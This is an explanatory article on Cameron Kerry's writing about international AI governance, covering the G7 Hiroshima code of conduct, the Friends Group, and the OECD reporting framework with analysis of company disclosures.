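# Cameron Kerry on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process and international AI governance

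## Kerry's work on AI cooperation and the bodies involved

Cameron F. Kerry is an American lawyer and a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington. He writes about privacy, artificial intelligence (AI), and how governments can cooperate on rules for both. He argues that many connected bodies should share the work of governing AI, often with democracies moving first, rather than leaving it to one global authority. His main example is the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort on advanced AI that the Group of Seven (G7) began in 2023.

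Before working on AI governance, Kerry was general counsel of the US Department of Commerce under President Obama and for a time its acting secretary. He also led the administration's work on consumer privacy. The department houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which helps industry develop technical standards. In *Small Yards, Big Tents*, Kerry (2024) discloses that he played some part in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a flexible guide to managing security risks, which he calls a precursor of the agency's later framework for AI risks. His proposals for AI similarly favor guidance that experts write and organizations adopt voluntarily, while government convenes the meetings and funds some of the research.

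### The Forum for Cooperation on AI

Much of Kerry's writing on AI comes out of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings founded in 2019 with the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a research institute in Brussels. Kerry leads it with Elham Tabassi of Brookings and Andrea Renda of CEPS. The forum started as a transatlantic conversation among Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia, Japan and Singapore joined later. According to Brookings, the forum holds regular dialogues between senior officials from these seven governments and experts from companies, universities and civil society. The twenty-ninth dialogue on Brookings' list, on March 31, 2026, dealt with how unevenly the economic gains from AI are spreading.

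The forum has no authority over anyone and mostly produces written work. Officials and experts talk under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Kerry and his co-authors add interviews and their own research, then publish conclusions under their own names. For the 2024 report, forum participants with long experience of standards work also reviewed a draft. This method gives the authors an unusually good view of what officials think, but nobody outside the room can trace the claims they attribute to participants.

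In *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2021) list Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US State Department among Brookings' donors, and name Facebook, Google and Microsoft as donor members of CEPS. They state that no donation influenced the findings. Nothing in the disclosure suggests otherwise, but these companies have a stake in letting industry lead the writing of technical standards, which the forum's authors consistently favor.

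### Binding law, voluntary commitments and who makes them

A court or regulator can enforce a binding law. The leading example for AI is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. Companies must meet its requirements to sell high-risk systems in Europe. A treaty binds the countries that join it. In 2021 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, was studying whether to write an AI treaty, and it adopted one in 2024.

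A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a government or a company. Breaking it may damage the government's or company's reputation or business, but no regulator can impose a fine for the breach alone. Voluntary commitments can still become enforceable. Under two successive EU-US arrangements on personal data, an American company could choose whether to sign up to a set of privacy principles, but once it had written them into its privacy policy, the US Federal Trade Commission could enforce them. Legislators can also copy a voluntary text into law.

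The bodies at the center of Kerry's work deal almost entirely in voluntary instruments on AI.

The **G7** consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The group cannot legislate. Its leaders and ministers issue joint statements, and each government decides what to do about them at home.

The **OECD** (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a body of mostly wealthy democracies with a permanent staff that collects data and compares policies. Its members adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019. The principles are not binding, but Kerry and colleagues record that by 2021, 42 countries had signed them and the G20, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, had based its own AI principles on them. The OECD can monitor how countries apply the principles and publish what it finds, but it cannot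 punish a country that ignores them.

The **Global Partnership on AI** (GPAI) grew out of a G7 effort led by Canada and France. By 2021 it had 18 member countries plus the EU, and expert working groups on topics such as data governance and the future of work. It ran studies and projects but did not set rules. The OECD already supplied GPAI's secretariat when the partnership merged with the OECD's own AI work in 2024.

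The **United Nations** has spread its work on AI over many agencies. In 2021 its telecommunications agency, the ITU, was running a yearly summit on using AI for development goals, and its educational and cultural agency, UNESCO, was drafting recommendations on AI ethics. By 2023 there was also a push at the UN for a Global Digital Compact and a global governance body. The UN's strength is that nearly every country belongs to it, but its agencies' recommendations on AI are not legally binding.

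**Technical standards organizations** write detailed specifications that let products work together or give companies a common way to test and manage them. Wi-Fi, for instance, uses the IEEE 802.11 standard. For AI, the main organizations are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the standards arm of the IEEE, an engineers' association. In ISO and IEC, each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body, while IEEE working groups are open to individuals or organizations, depending on the project. Companies may ignore the resulting standards, but doing so can be expensive. Governments write standards into regulations, and World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations for goods on international standards where suitable ones exist. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that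 follows an officially recognized European standard is presumed to comply with the law, and European bodies often base such standards on ISO and IEC texts.

### The 2021 report

*Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, where Kerry's later argument begins, came out in October 2021 after eight roundtables held over a year. Kerry wrote it with his Brookings colleagues Joshua Meltzer and Alex Engler, and with Renda and Rosanna Fanni of CEPS.

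Kerry and colleagues give seven reasons for governments to cooperate, several of which concern scale. AI research requires data, computing power and skilled people, so countries that each build everything themselves duplicate one another's work. As a model for cooperation, they cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose computing grid links 170 centers in 42 countries. Scale also matters for markets. If every government writes different rules, a developer may have to build a different version of its system for each country, which small firms can least afford. With aligned rules, a company could assemble one product from specialized parts made in several countries, such as a Canadian language model and a Japanese video analysis system.

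To show how expensive regulatory divergence can be, the authors cite a 2018 OECD estimate that differing regulations cost the world's financial services industry about $780 billion a year, or 5 to 10 percent of its turnover. Finance had accumulated detailed national rules over a long period, whereas AI in 2021 had hardly any, so the estimate illustrates a risk for AI firms rather than a cost they were already paying.

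The other reasons concern trust, trade, shared problems such as climate change and pandemics, and the protection of democratic values. The authors also expect aligned rules to help regulators, since companies would gain less from seeking out the country with the weakest rules. They argue that AI policy was still new everywhere, so governments could align their rules before passing them, rather than after each had a finished law to defend.

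They thought three areas were ready for closer cooperation: regulation, technical standards, and joint research and development. They treated cross-border data sharing separately because privacy law already governed so much of it. Within regulation, the most promising common ground was the risk-based approach, which places stricter obligations on uses of AI that could do more harm. The EU and the United States had both endorsed some form of it.

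For the means, the authors borrow a scale from the OECD. At the light end, governments merely exchange information. Further along, they recognize each other's approvals or put regulatory provisions into trade agreements, and at the far end a supranational institution harmonizes the rules for all of them. Many of the 15 recommendations sit towards the light end. Among them:

- Governments should commit to coordinating with one another before they adopt AI policies, starting with simple national declarations.
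- They should agree on one broad definition of AI that does not depend on any particular technique. The authors considered this urgent, because the EU was already writing a definition into law.
- They should settle on "redlines", meaning uses of AI that none of them would allow. Generalized social scoring by governments would go on the list first.
- They should pool what they learn from regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new technology where the legal position is uncertain. Eventually a developer might go through a trial in one country and have it count in others.
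- They should launch a large joint research project on a global problem, along the lines of CERN or the Human Genome Project.

The research project is the most ambitious item on the list, and its purpose is partly diplomatic. Kerry and his co-authors suspected that officials would settle their differences over risk and ethics faster if they had to run a project together than if they kept debating principles. They also concede that the great scientific collaborations flourished in the 1990s, when international conditions were far more favorable.

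### Shared principles and admitted differences

This cooperation rests on democracy partly for a practical reason. The seven governments already had close ties in trade and security, and together they accounted for almost half of world GDP. The deeper reason is that AI rules involve judgments about rights, even though standards and trade rules might seem to be technical matters. For example, a government deciding whether police may scan faces in a public square is making a decision about privacy and free expression. Kerry and colleagues think governments will cooperate more easily on such questions if they start from similar commitments.

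Kerry and his co-authors object to China's use of technology to monitor and score its population, its export of surveillance tools, and industrial policies that could split the world into incompatible technical systems. They want a cooperative framework among democracies as a counterweight. Yet they acknowledge that China's published ethical principles for AI match Western ones in material ways. This concession is important because it means that endorsing such principles cannot set the democracies apart. The case for their coalition has to rest on how governments use AI and whether citizens can hold them to account. Kerry and his co-authors also recommend encouraging China to participate in standards bodies, while agreeing on consequences for any country that uses those bodies to stall. The plan therefore seeks China's cooperation in standards bodies while building a coalition against its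 model elsewhere, which is coherent but will be hard to carry out.

Among the seven, agreement on principles was already wide. The authors reproduce a comparison by BSA, a software industry group, of the frameworks of Australia, the EU, Japan, Singapore and the OECD. All five covered fairness and explainability. There were gaps, though: BSA found that Japan's framework did not address a risk-based approach and that Singapore's did not address privacy and security. The authors regard agreement of this kind as the easy part. Putting the principles into effect was where the governments differed:

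| Question | Differences in 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| Is a general AI law needed? | The EU had proposed one. Japan considered binding requirements across all sectors unnecessary for the time being, and Singapore relied on voluntary guidance. |
| How should regulators weigh risk? | The EU proposal sorted uses into four levels of risk to safety and fundamental rights. US guidance told agencies to weigh expected harms against expected benefits, and not to try to prevent every foreseeable risk. |
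| What counts as AI? | Each of the seven had its own definition, and the US one had five parts. |
| Who may move personal data abroad? | EU law restricts transfers to countries without equivalent protection. The United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law. |

The authors criticize both the United States and the EU on data. They write that the United States argues for free flows of data from a weak position as long as it lacks a privacy law, and that the EU's rules get in the way of legitimate research, including medical research. Since countries have different legal traditions and economies, the authors judge full convergence among the G7 countries unlikely and do not ask for it. They want interoperability, meaning that different countries' rules work together well enough that a company meeting one set has gone far towards meeting another.

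### Small yards, big tents

In March 2024 Kerry wrote a paper of his own on the standards part of this program, with "small yards" and "big tents" in its title. The first phrase comes from Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, who described American export controls as "a small yard with a high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few things. Kerry argues that Washington should claim a leading role in standards only where it can name a concrete security interest, such as defense procurement, and should otherwise leave the work to the experts and companies that normally do it. He gives the European Commission similar advice about writing its own specifications. The "big tents" refer to wider participation. AI standards touch on matters such as discrimination, so he thinks engineers from large companies should not settle them alone, and critics have long complained that private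 interests dominate standards bodies without democratic oversight. Kerry thinks wider participation would bring in missing knowledge and make people more willing to accept the results. He sees the time and expertise the work requires as a bigger obstacle than the membership fee, and suggests that standards bodies explore using intermediaries to speak, and even vote, for consumers and small firms.

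## How the Hiroshima code was made, what it asks and how it spread

Kerry's best example of democracies moving first is the G7. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) call it an "incubator" in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, because a few rich democracies start an initiative that larger bodies then take up and extend to more countries. They count three such cases in under a decade, the third being the Hiroshima AI Process.

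### The two earlier initiatives

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2016 and proposed that the group's digital ministers study "networked AI". The OECD took over the project and developed it into the OECD AI Principles of 2019, which the G20 then drew on. Kerry and colleagues write that 44 countries had adopted the principles by early 2025.

The second initiative became GPAI. Canada and France first envisioned an "international panel on AI" modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Instead, the partnership that opened in 2020 with 15 members had experts and officials work out how to apply the OECD principles. It grew to 29 members, and the 2024 merger with the OECD's work brought together 44 governments. The 2025 paper dates the Canadian and French G7 presidencies to 2017 and 2018, but they were in 2018 and 2019. Kerry (2024),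 in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, correctly dates Canada's G7 initiative to 2018.

Both episodes fit the description of the G7 as an incubator, since work that began there ended up in bodies several times its size. They are weaker evidence that the work needed the G7 to start. According to the paper itself, the IEEE published broad AI ethics principles before any intergovernmental body did, and by 2023 researchers had counted 200 sets of principles and guidelines from organizations of all kinds.

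### How the code came together in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Japan took over the G7 presidency again a few weeks later. At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the leaders told their ministers to start work on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. At about the same time, American and European officials agreed through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council to draft a code of conduct for such systems. In July the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading American developers.

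In his 2024 article, Kerry describes the three efforts as converging on the Hiroshima code. The 2025 paper gives more weight to the White House commitments, calling them the basis of the G7 documents. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, the developer Inflection AI, which had made those commitments in July, praised the code for extending them beyond the United States. The G7 governments built their code partly from promises that companies had already made, which helps to explain how they finished a text in less than six months.

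The official documents came out in stages, which later accounts sometimes run together:

- On September 7, 2023, G7 ministers welcomed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI.
- On October 30, the leaders welcomed two texts for organizations developing advanced AI: a set of 11 Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they also told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year.
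- On December 1, the ministers endorsed that framework. As the G7 (2023) set it out, it had four parts: the OECD report, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct and a program of joint projects. The joint projects were new, and so was a version of the Guiding Principles for everyone who builds, provides or uses advanced AI.

So the code dates from October and the full framework from December. The background section of CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a reference page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American nonprofit, wrongly says the leaders agreed the framework in October, although the page's own timeline gives the correct date. Kerry's two articles similarly misdate the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park to October. The G7 leaders wrote on October 30 that they looked forward to the summit on November 1 and 2.

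### Principles for everyone, a code for developers

The Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct share 11 headings, in almost the same words. They differ in who should follow them and how much explanation they include.

The final Guiding Principles apply to all "AI actors", which include a hospital using a chatbot as well as the company that built it. Each actor should apply the principles as far as its role allows, since some make sense only for a developer. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* gives each of the first 11 principles a single sentence. It adds a twelfth, on responsible use, which encourages everyone to improve their own and others' understanding of AI and to share information about new risks.

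The Code of Conduct is for organizations developing the most advanced systems, whether they are companies, universities or public bodies. Under each heading, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* adds between a few sentences and a page and a half of guidance. The 11 actions fall into four kinds of work:

| Work for the developer | Actions, with their numbers in the code |
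| --- | --- |
| Find and reduce risks | Test systems and reduce risks throughout development and before release (1). Watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release (2). |
| Inform others | Publish what systems can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for (3). Share information on incidents and dangers with other developers, governments and researchers (4). Help people recognize AI-generated content, for example with watermarks (7). |
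| Run the organization responsibly | Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk (5). Protect models, servers and data against intruders and insiders (6). Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property (11). |
| Contribute to wider goals | Put research on risks first (8). Build AI for problems such as climate change, health and education (9). Help to develop and use international technical standards (10). |

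The code is more detailed on some topics than on others. Markers on AI-generated content should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. Developers should keep model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, in a secure environment with limited access. On copyright, the G7 only encourages developers to adopt "appropriate safeguards".

### What one action leaves to the company

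Action 1 has the longest guidance. The code lists seven kinds of risk that deserve attention, including models that could help someone build a biological weapon, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Under the code, companies should test for these risks using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One suggested method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. The tests should take place in a secure setting and at several points, especially before release. Companies should also keep records and reduce any risks they find.

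The company makes almost every decision that would determine how safe the release is. It chooses the tests and the outside testers and decides how much access to give them. The code contains no score or threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous. Systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", and the introduction to the code adds that organizations should not develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial" ones. But the company judges what is unreasonable or substantial, and it can attend to the seven risks "as appropriate". If two companies got the same worrying test result, one could release its model and the other could hold its model back, and both could plausibly claim to have followed action 1.

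The code is not enforceable. The G7 presents it as voluntary guidance until governments write more lasting rules, and the code provides for no regulator, complaints procedure or penalties. Countries may implement the actions in different ways. But the G7 did promise tools for monitoring how organizations apply the code, which led to the OECD's Reporting Framework in 2025.

### An outside assessment

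Habuka and Socol de la Osa, two law scholars at Japanese universities, compared the code with the AI policies of Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States as they stood in 2024 (*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, 2025). They found a large overlap and concluded that the code could serve as a common reference point for all five, which is close to what Kerry means by interoperability.

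They say the code could have legal effects if legislators borrow from it, companies write it into contracts, or a court considers it when deciding whether a developer was careless. Japan has gone furthest by including the Hiroshima principles for advanced systems in its *AI Guidelines for Business* of April 2024, although those guidelines are also voluntary.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa mainly criticize the code for being too vague to give developers practical guidance. For example, it does not specify which systems count as "advanced". They think the G7 probably left this open so that the text could keep up with the technology, but a developer whose system is near the boundary cannot tell whether the code applies. They would add a shared glossary, categories of risk, and standard formats for transparency and incident reports. They would also like the G7 to consider remedies for people harmed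 by AI systems and limits on governments' own use of AI.

The overlap they found is less reassuring because the code is vague. Most serious AI policies call for testing, security and transparency, so a text that calls for these in general terms will match nearly all of them. A company that follows the code may still have to do most of the work required by the EU's AI Act, and only a comparison of detailed requirements could show how much remains. Two of the policies in the comparison also ended in January 2025, when Canada's AI bill lapsed and President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

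### The Friends Group

The G7 ministers planned from the start to seek support from other governments. On May 2, 2024, at an OECD meeting in Paris, Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Friends Group. Kishida said in *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event* that it began with 49 countries and regions, many of them OECD members.

Kerry's figures for the group's size vary, mostly because it has grown. In August 2024 he wrote of 53 nations. The February 2025 paper gives 49 governments "beyond the G7" in one passage and 56 governments in another, and he and his co-authors later give 57 countries and one region. By March 2026 there were 66 countries and regions. The figure of 49 "beyond the G7" appears to be a mistake, because 49 was Kishida's total for the launch and Japan counts itself as a member. The totals therefore overstate how many governments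 outside the G7 have joined.

Joining the group commits a government to very little. *Supporters*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, defines the group as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process and lists no duties. Kishida said members would work together to implement the principles and the code. But a government can join without passing a law or persuading any company to adopt the code, so the membership figures are a better measure of diplomatic goodwill than of changes in how developers behave.

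Attendance is another rough measure of interest. According to the ministry's account, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), 34 of the group's 66 members took part in the meeting, held in Tokyo on March 15 and 16, 2026. Ministers represented nine of them, including Cambodia, Norway and Peru. Japan was the only G7 country among the nine. Thirty-two organizations from the Partners' Community also attended. Japan had launched this parallel group for companies, international bodies and nonprofits a year earlier with 16 members, and it had since grown to 38.

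The meeting ended with an action plan for the coming year. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) divides it into governance and the practical use of AI. Under governance, Japan and Singapore will compare the Hiroshima code with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Thailand will host a workshop where officials from the region try out an OECD policy toolkit and suggest changes. SaferAI, a European nonprofit, plans a workshop on estimating large-scale risks from the most advanced systems. Under practical use, the World Bank and Japan will run courses on skills, infrastructure and AI suited to local languages, and Japan's development agency will expand its online teaching for poorer countries.

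All of this is voluntary, and some entries are more substantial than others. The Thai and Singaporean projects could make the code more useful in countries that did not help write it. Several company entries mostly describe what the companies already do. Autodesk, a design software firm, lists the transparency cards it has published, and Anthropic lists its existing safety publications. Only four countries (Egypt, Japan, Singapore and Thailand) have ministries or agencies leading projects. The plan includes no project to revise the code itself.

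### Whether seven governments should write the first draft

Kerry and colleagues think it makes sense for rules of this kind to start with the G7, though they admit it is "a distinctly narrow and wealthy group". Companies in G7 countries were developing and deploying AI fastest, so these governments had legal authority over those firms and faced the risks first. They also had the experts and money for detailed work. Because they broadly agreed with one another, they could finish a text while a larger body was still negotiating.

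The code took less than six months, so its speed is hard to dispute. The argument from legal authority has weakened. In the same paper, the authors note that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model in January 2025 that rivaled leading American ones on some tests, and they accept that such shifts would reshape AI governance. A code that G7 governments write for companies under their own jurisdiction gives them no authority over a developer in China.

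The main objection is that governments outside the G7 did not help draft the rules that the G7 now asks them to support. In 2024 a UN advisory body made a broader version of this complaint, counting the countries that belonged to none of the main AI agreements outside the UN. Kerry replied that such counts leave out the indirect ways countries take part. The G7 includes the EU and invites the African Union and other guests to its summits. He also listed 19 countries, among them Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, that belonged to at least one of four groups: the OECD, GPAI, the Friends Group and the participants in the Bletchley summit.

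This shows that AI diplomacy reaches well beyond the G7, but it does not resolve the complaint about the code. China is on Kerry's list because it went to Bletchley, which had no role in writing the Hiroshima documents. The Friends Group was formed six months after the G7 finished the code, so its members could endorse the text but not shape it. The G7 did consult more widely in the autumn of 2023. The leaders told ministers to seek views from developing and emerging economies, and the ministers later thanked "numerous stakeholders around the globe". Yet the consultation had little visible effect, as the 11 principles from October went into the December framework unchanged as headings, with one addition.

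By 2025 Kerry and his co-authors had moved some way towards the critics. They write that the G7's results need support from a wider range of governments to be legitimate, and that "broader outreach is still needed". The G7 has said it will review and update both texts, so the most direct remedy would be a revision that Friends Group members helped to write. Some governments are meanwhile turning to other bodies. Brazil attended the Tokyo meeting only as an observer, and in July 2026 it was among the 29 founding signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a body that China promotes, as reported in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

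## What companies disclose under the code and what Kerry's team found

The Reporting Framework, the G7's tool for monitoring the Code of Conduct, is a public questionnaire in which organizations describe what they do to follow each part of the code. G7 ministers committed to a monitoring scheme in the Trento Declaration of March 2024 and asked the OECD to design it. The OECD lists 17 organizations that advised on the design, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. After a pilot in mid-2024, the OECD launched the framework at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

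### How reporting works

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, which covered finding risks, managing them, publishing information about AI systems, internal governance, labeling AI-generated content, safety research and work on wider social goals. A few questions needed only a yes or no, but most asked for a description, with no set length or format.

An organization could report if it developed or deployed advanced AI and was based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or another place that had adopted the OECD AI Principles. The first condition excluded almost no organizations, because the OECD defined advanced AI as roughly any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. Google, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea all filed reports.

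The OECD publishes organizations' reports in full without assessing whether they are true. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organization attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Before publication, OECD staff confirm only that the organization is based in an eligible place, has answered every question and has provided working links. The OECD also adds the organization's name and logo to a public list, but says this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

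The OECD may remove an organization whose actions contradict what it reported. But OECD staff do not check whether organizations do what they report, so they would probably learn of a breach only from a journalist, a regulator or an insider.

### One question in three company reports

The first question is how an organization defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The answer matters because the code leaves companies to interpret that phrase.

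Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists three dangerous capabilities that the company tracks in its most powerful models: giving significant help to someone building a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, giving similar help with a highly destructive cyberattack, and doing expert-level work autonomously, including AI research. Microsoft may release a model that it rates low or medium risk, with suitable safeguards. A high or critical rating leads to further review and stronger protections. If the company finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it promises to pause development and deployment.

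In this answer, Microsoft lists the dangers it looks for and makes a public promise that readers can hold it to, but it does not specify how much help counts as "significant", which ratings its own models received, or whether it has ever paused anything. Its next answers explain its testing in some detail, including a method in which one AI model plays a hostile user and another scores the results. Microsoft does not give the scores, though, so readers cannot tell how well its safeguards work.

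Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with one sentence directing the reader to a section of the company's website. Anthropic answered most of the questionnaire this way. The linked pages have real content, but the company can rewrite them at any time. By July 2026, the page behind the first answer, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, mentioned compliance with SB 53, a California AI law enacted after Anthropic filed its report. Someone following the link then could not tell from the report what the page had said in April 2025.

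OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) falls in between. It relies on the company's existing safety policy but explains in the answer itself that OpenAI grades models by capability and requires safeguards for any that reach "High".

### The January 2026 study

Kerry and nine co-authors from Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, reviewed the first round of reporting. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, used three kinds of evidence: the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, 110 responses to a survey, and interviews with people who had designed the framework or might use it. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

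The survey used a convenience sample recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the results do not represent the AI field as a whole. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. People in these networks probably follow AI policy more closely than most of the industry, so awareness elsewhere is likely to be lower.

The reports themselves are firmer evidence, since anyone can read them. They varied a great deal:

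| Feature | The 24 reports |
| --- | --- |
| Country | Japan 9, United States 7, Canada 2, Germany 2, and one each from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea |
| Size of organization | 18 large (250 or more employees), 3 medium-sized (50 to 249), 3 micro (fewer than 10) |
| Length | 9 to 60 pages |
| Subject | 13 described company-wide practices, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and 1 concentrated on models |
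| Point of view | 8 wrote mainly as developers, 6 as deployers, and 10 took a mixed or other approach |

The central finding is that the framework's flexibility lets very different organizations take part but makes their reports hard to compare. Each organization could decide what to cover and in how much depth, so participants could include a telephone company, a tiny consultancy and a developer of leading AI models. But if one company describes a single model and another describes its general policies, a customer cannot tell which tests more carefully. The length of a report does not show this either. According to the table of submissions by Bogen and colleagues, TELUS Digital filed the second-longest report, at 43 pages, but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI.

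Even the fuller answers were hard to verify. Most organizations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or trying out. They described red-teaming programs but rarely included error rates or test scores. Bogen and colleagues blame this partly on the questions, many of which asked whether an organization did something without asking how. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to say they had policies but gave little detail about how they kept personal information out of a model's training data or answers.

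### Why the largest developers may disclose less

The study suggests that smaller companies can write more detailed reports than those with the most staff and the most advanced models. Larger firms tended to rely on links to their own policies and system cards (documents that describe a system's tests and limits). Smaller firms more often answered in the report itself, and some used it to look more mature than their size would suggest.

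Bogen and colleagues think competition and exposure to regulators probably shape what the leading developers reveal. A company under close public scrutiny may prefer to refer readers to documents it has already prepared and can keep revising. This is plausible, but the study has no direct evidence of motive. A company with a long system card may link to it to avoid repeating its contents, and the card may contain more than a report would. Microsoft also faces scrutiny, but it filed the longest report.

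Companies also have mixed feelings about being compared. A format that makes practices visible benefits firms with strong ones but exposes gaps at others, which gives those firms a reason to keep the format loose. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed participating companies and held a consultation in 2025, and their proposal to score or rank the reports met objections.

### More detail or more participants

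Some of the study's recommendations would make the reports more informative. The OECD would publish examples of good answers, set minimum expectations and ask for some quantitative measures. Companies would answer in the report itself and disclose whether anyone independent has audited their claims. The study also suggests more pointed questions, such as who has authority to make decisions in high-risk situations and whether safety teams are independent of product teams.

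Other recommendations would bring in more organizations. The OECD could mark which questions apply to developers and which to deployers, and let readers filter the reports by type and size of company. Governments could count a good report in a company's favor when they buy AI systems.

The two aims conflict because the framework is voluntary and every extra question takes staff time. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that asking for too much could drive small companies away. They suggest a separate "HAIP-lite" questionnaire for companies that would struggle with the full one, so that the OECD does not have to lower its expectations for the rest.

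That would help small firms, but it would do little about large ones that can afford to report and choose not to. Fewer than half of the 17 organizations that advised on the framework had filed a report when the study came out, although they knew the questions well. Meta, one of the 17, was still not on the OECD's list at the end of November 2026. An advantage in winning government contracts seems a better incentive for such companies than a shorter form.

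Kerry's team also found that organizations from 13 Friends Group countries were ineligible to take part in the reporting, even though their governments could support the process: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Organizations from the three EU members on the list may have qualified anyway, because the EU itself had adopted the OECD AI Principles. For the other countries, the exclusion undercut the outreach the Friends Group was meant to provide. The team recommends opening the framework to every member of the group.

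### Donors and a later employer

The study reviewed reports filed by Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all Brookings donors. Kerry's team describes the donations as general and unrestricted and states, as Kerry and colleagues did in 2021, that none influenced the findings. The team also discloses that Joshua Meltzer contributed to the study while at Brookings but had since become a principal for global AI policy at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business.

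The study criticizes large developers, so there is no obvious sign of favor, but it does not name them. It identifies TELUS Digital and a small consultancy when discussing their answers, while the developers that "remained vague" about how their policies work in practice are anonymous. Readers have to go through the reports to identify them.

### Kerry's case for reporting, and a reply from India

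Brookings presented the study in Washington on January 22, 2026, shortly before India hosted an international AI summit. Most AI frameworks, including India's guidelines, contain principles of transparency and accountability. In the transcript of Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kerry argues that company reporting can "fill in some of the blanks" in these principles by helping to establish what they mean in practice.

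The three answers about unreasonable risk partly support this. Microsoft's answer gives the phrase some specific meaning, which another company could copy or a regulator could dispute. Anthropic's is informative only if the reader consults material outside the report. The benefit Kerry describes therefore depends on how companies answer, which the first version of the framework left largely up to them.

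Shatakratu Sahu, of the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum, welcomed the study but questioned the framework's reach. In two years of following AI governance in India, Sahu had not seen anyone treat it as the leading voluntary framework. Sahu advised its supporters to focus less on getting other countries to adopt it and to start from the transparency and accountability that both sides already wanted. In India that would mean working with the national AI safety institute and regulators in sectors such as finance and health. At the end of November 2026, the software company Infosys was still the only Indian organization on the OECD's list.

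### Version 2.0

At the same event Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, described work on a lighter version of the questionnaire for deployers and smaller companies. The OECD released version 2.0 on May 28, 2026, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. It revised the single questionnaire for everyone rather than creating a separate short form. The OECD now recommends whether model developers, application developers or deployers should answer each question, and many questions combine tick-boxes with space for a description.

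The question about risk shows the difference. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a company ticks boxes to say whether it keeps its own classification of risks and whether it requires extra safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. In a follow-up question, it explains how it decides that a severe risk has become "unreasonable". Companies without formal thresholds may describe how they make the decision instead. Readers should now find it easier to see at what point each company considers a risk unreasonable.

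The new format also makes companies' practices easier to count than they were in the first round of reports. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) covers the 31 reports filed between June and September 2026. Of the organizations that filed them, 26 build or deploy AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks using software tools. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments that went beyond the model to include the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. These figures depend on what companies choose to say about themselves.

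By November 30, 2026, the OECD's list had grown to 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. France had none in 2025 and ten in 2026, when it held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. This suggests that a government can recruit companies when it tries.

Keeping participants is harder, as nine of the 25 organizations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed again. Both were on the OECD (2026) list of more than 50 organizations that had pledged in May to use the new version. Fewer than half of those on the list had done so by the end of November. The rest still had time, since the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) sets a deadline of January 15, 2027, for inclusion in its next full analysis.

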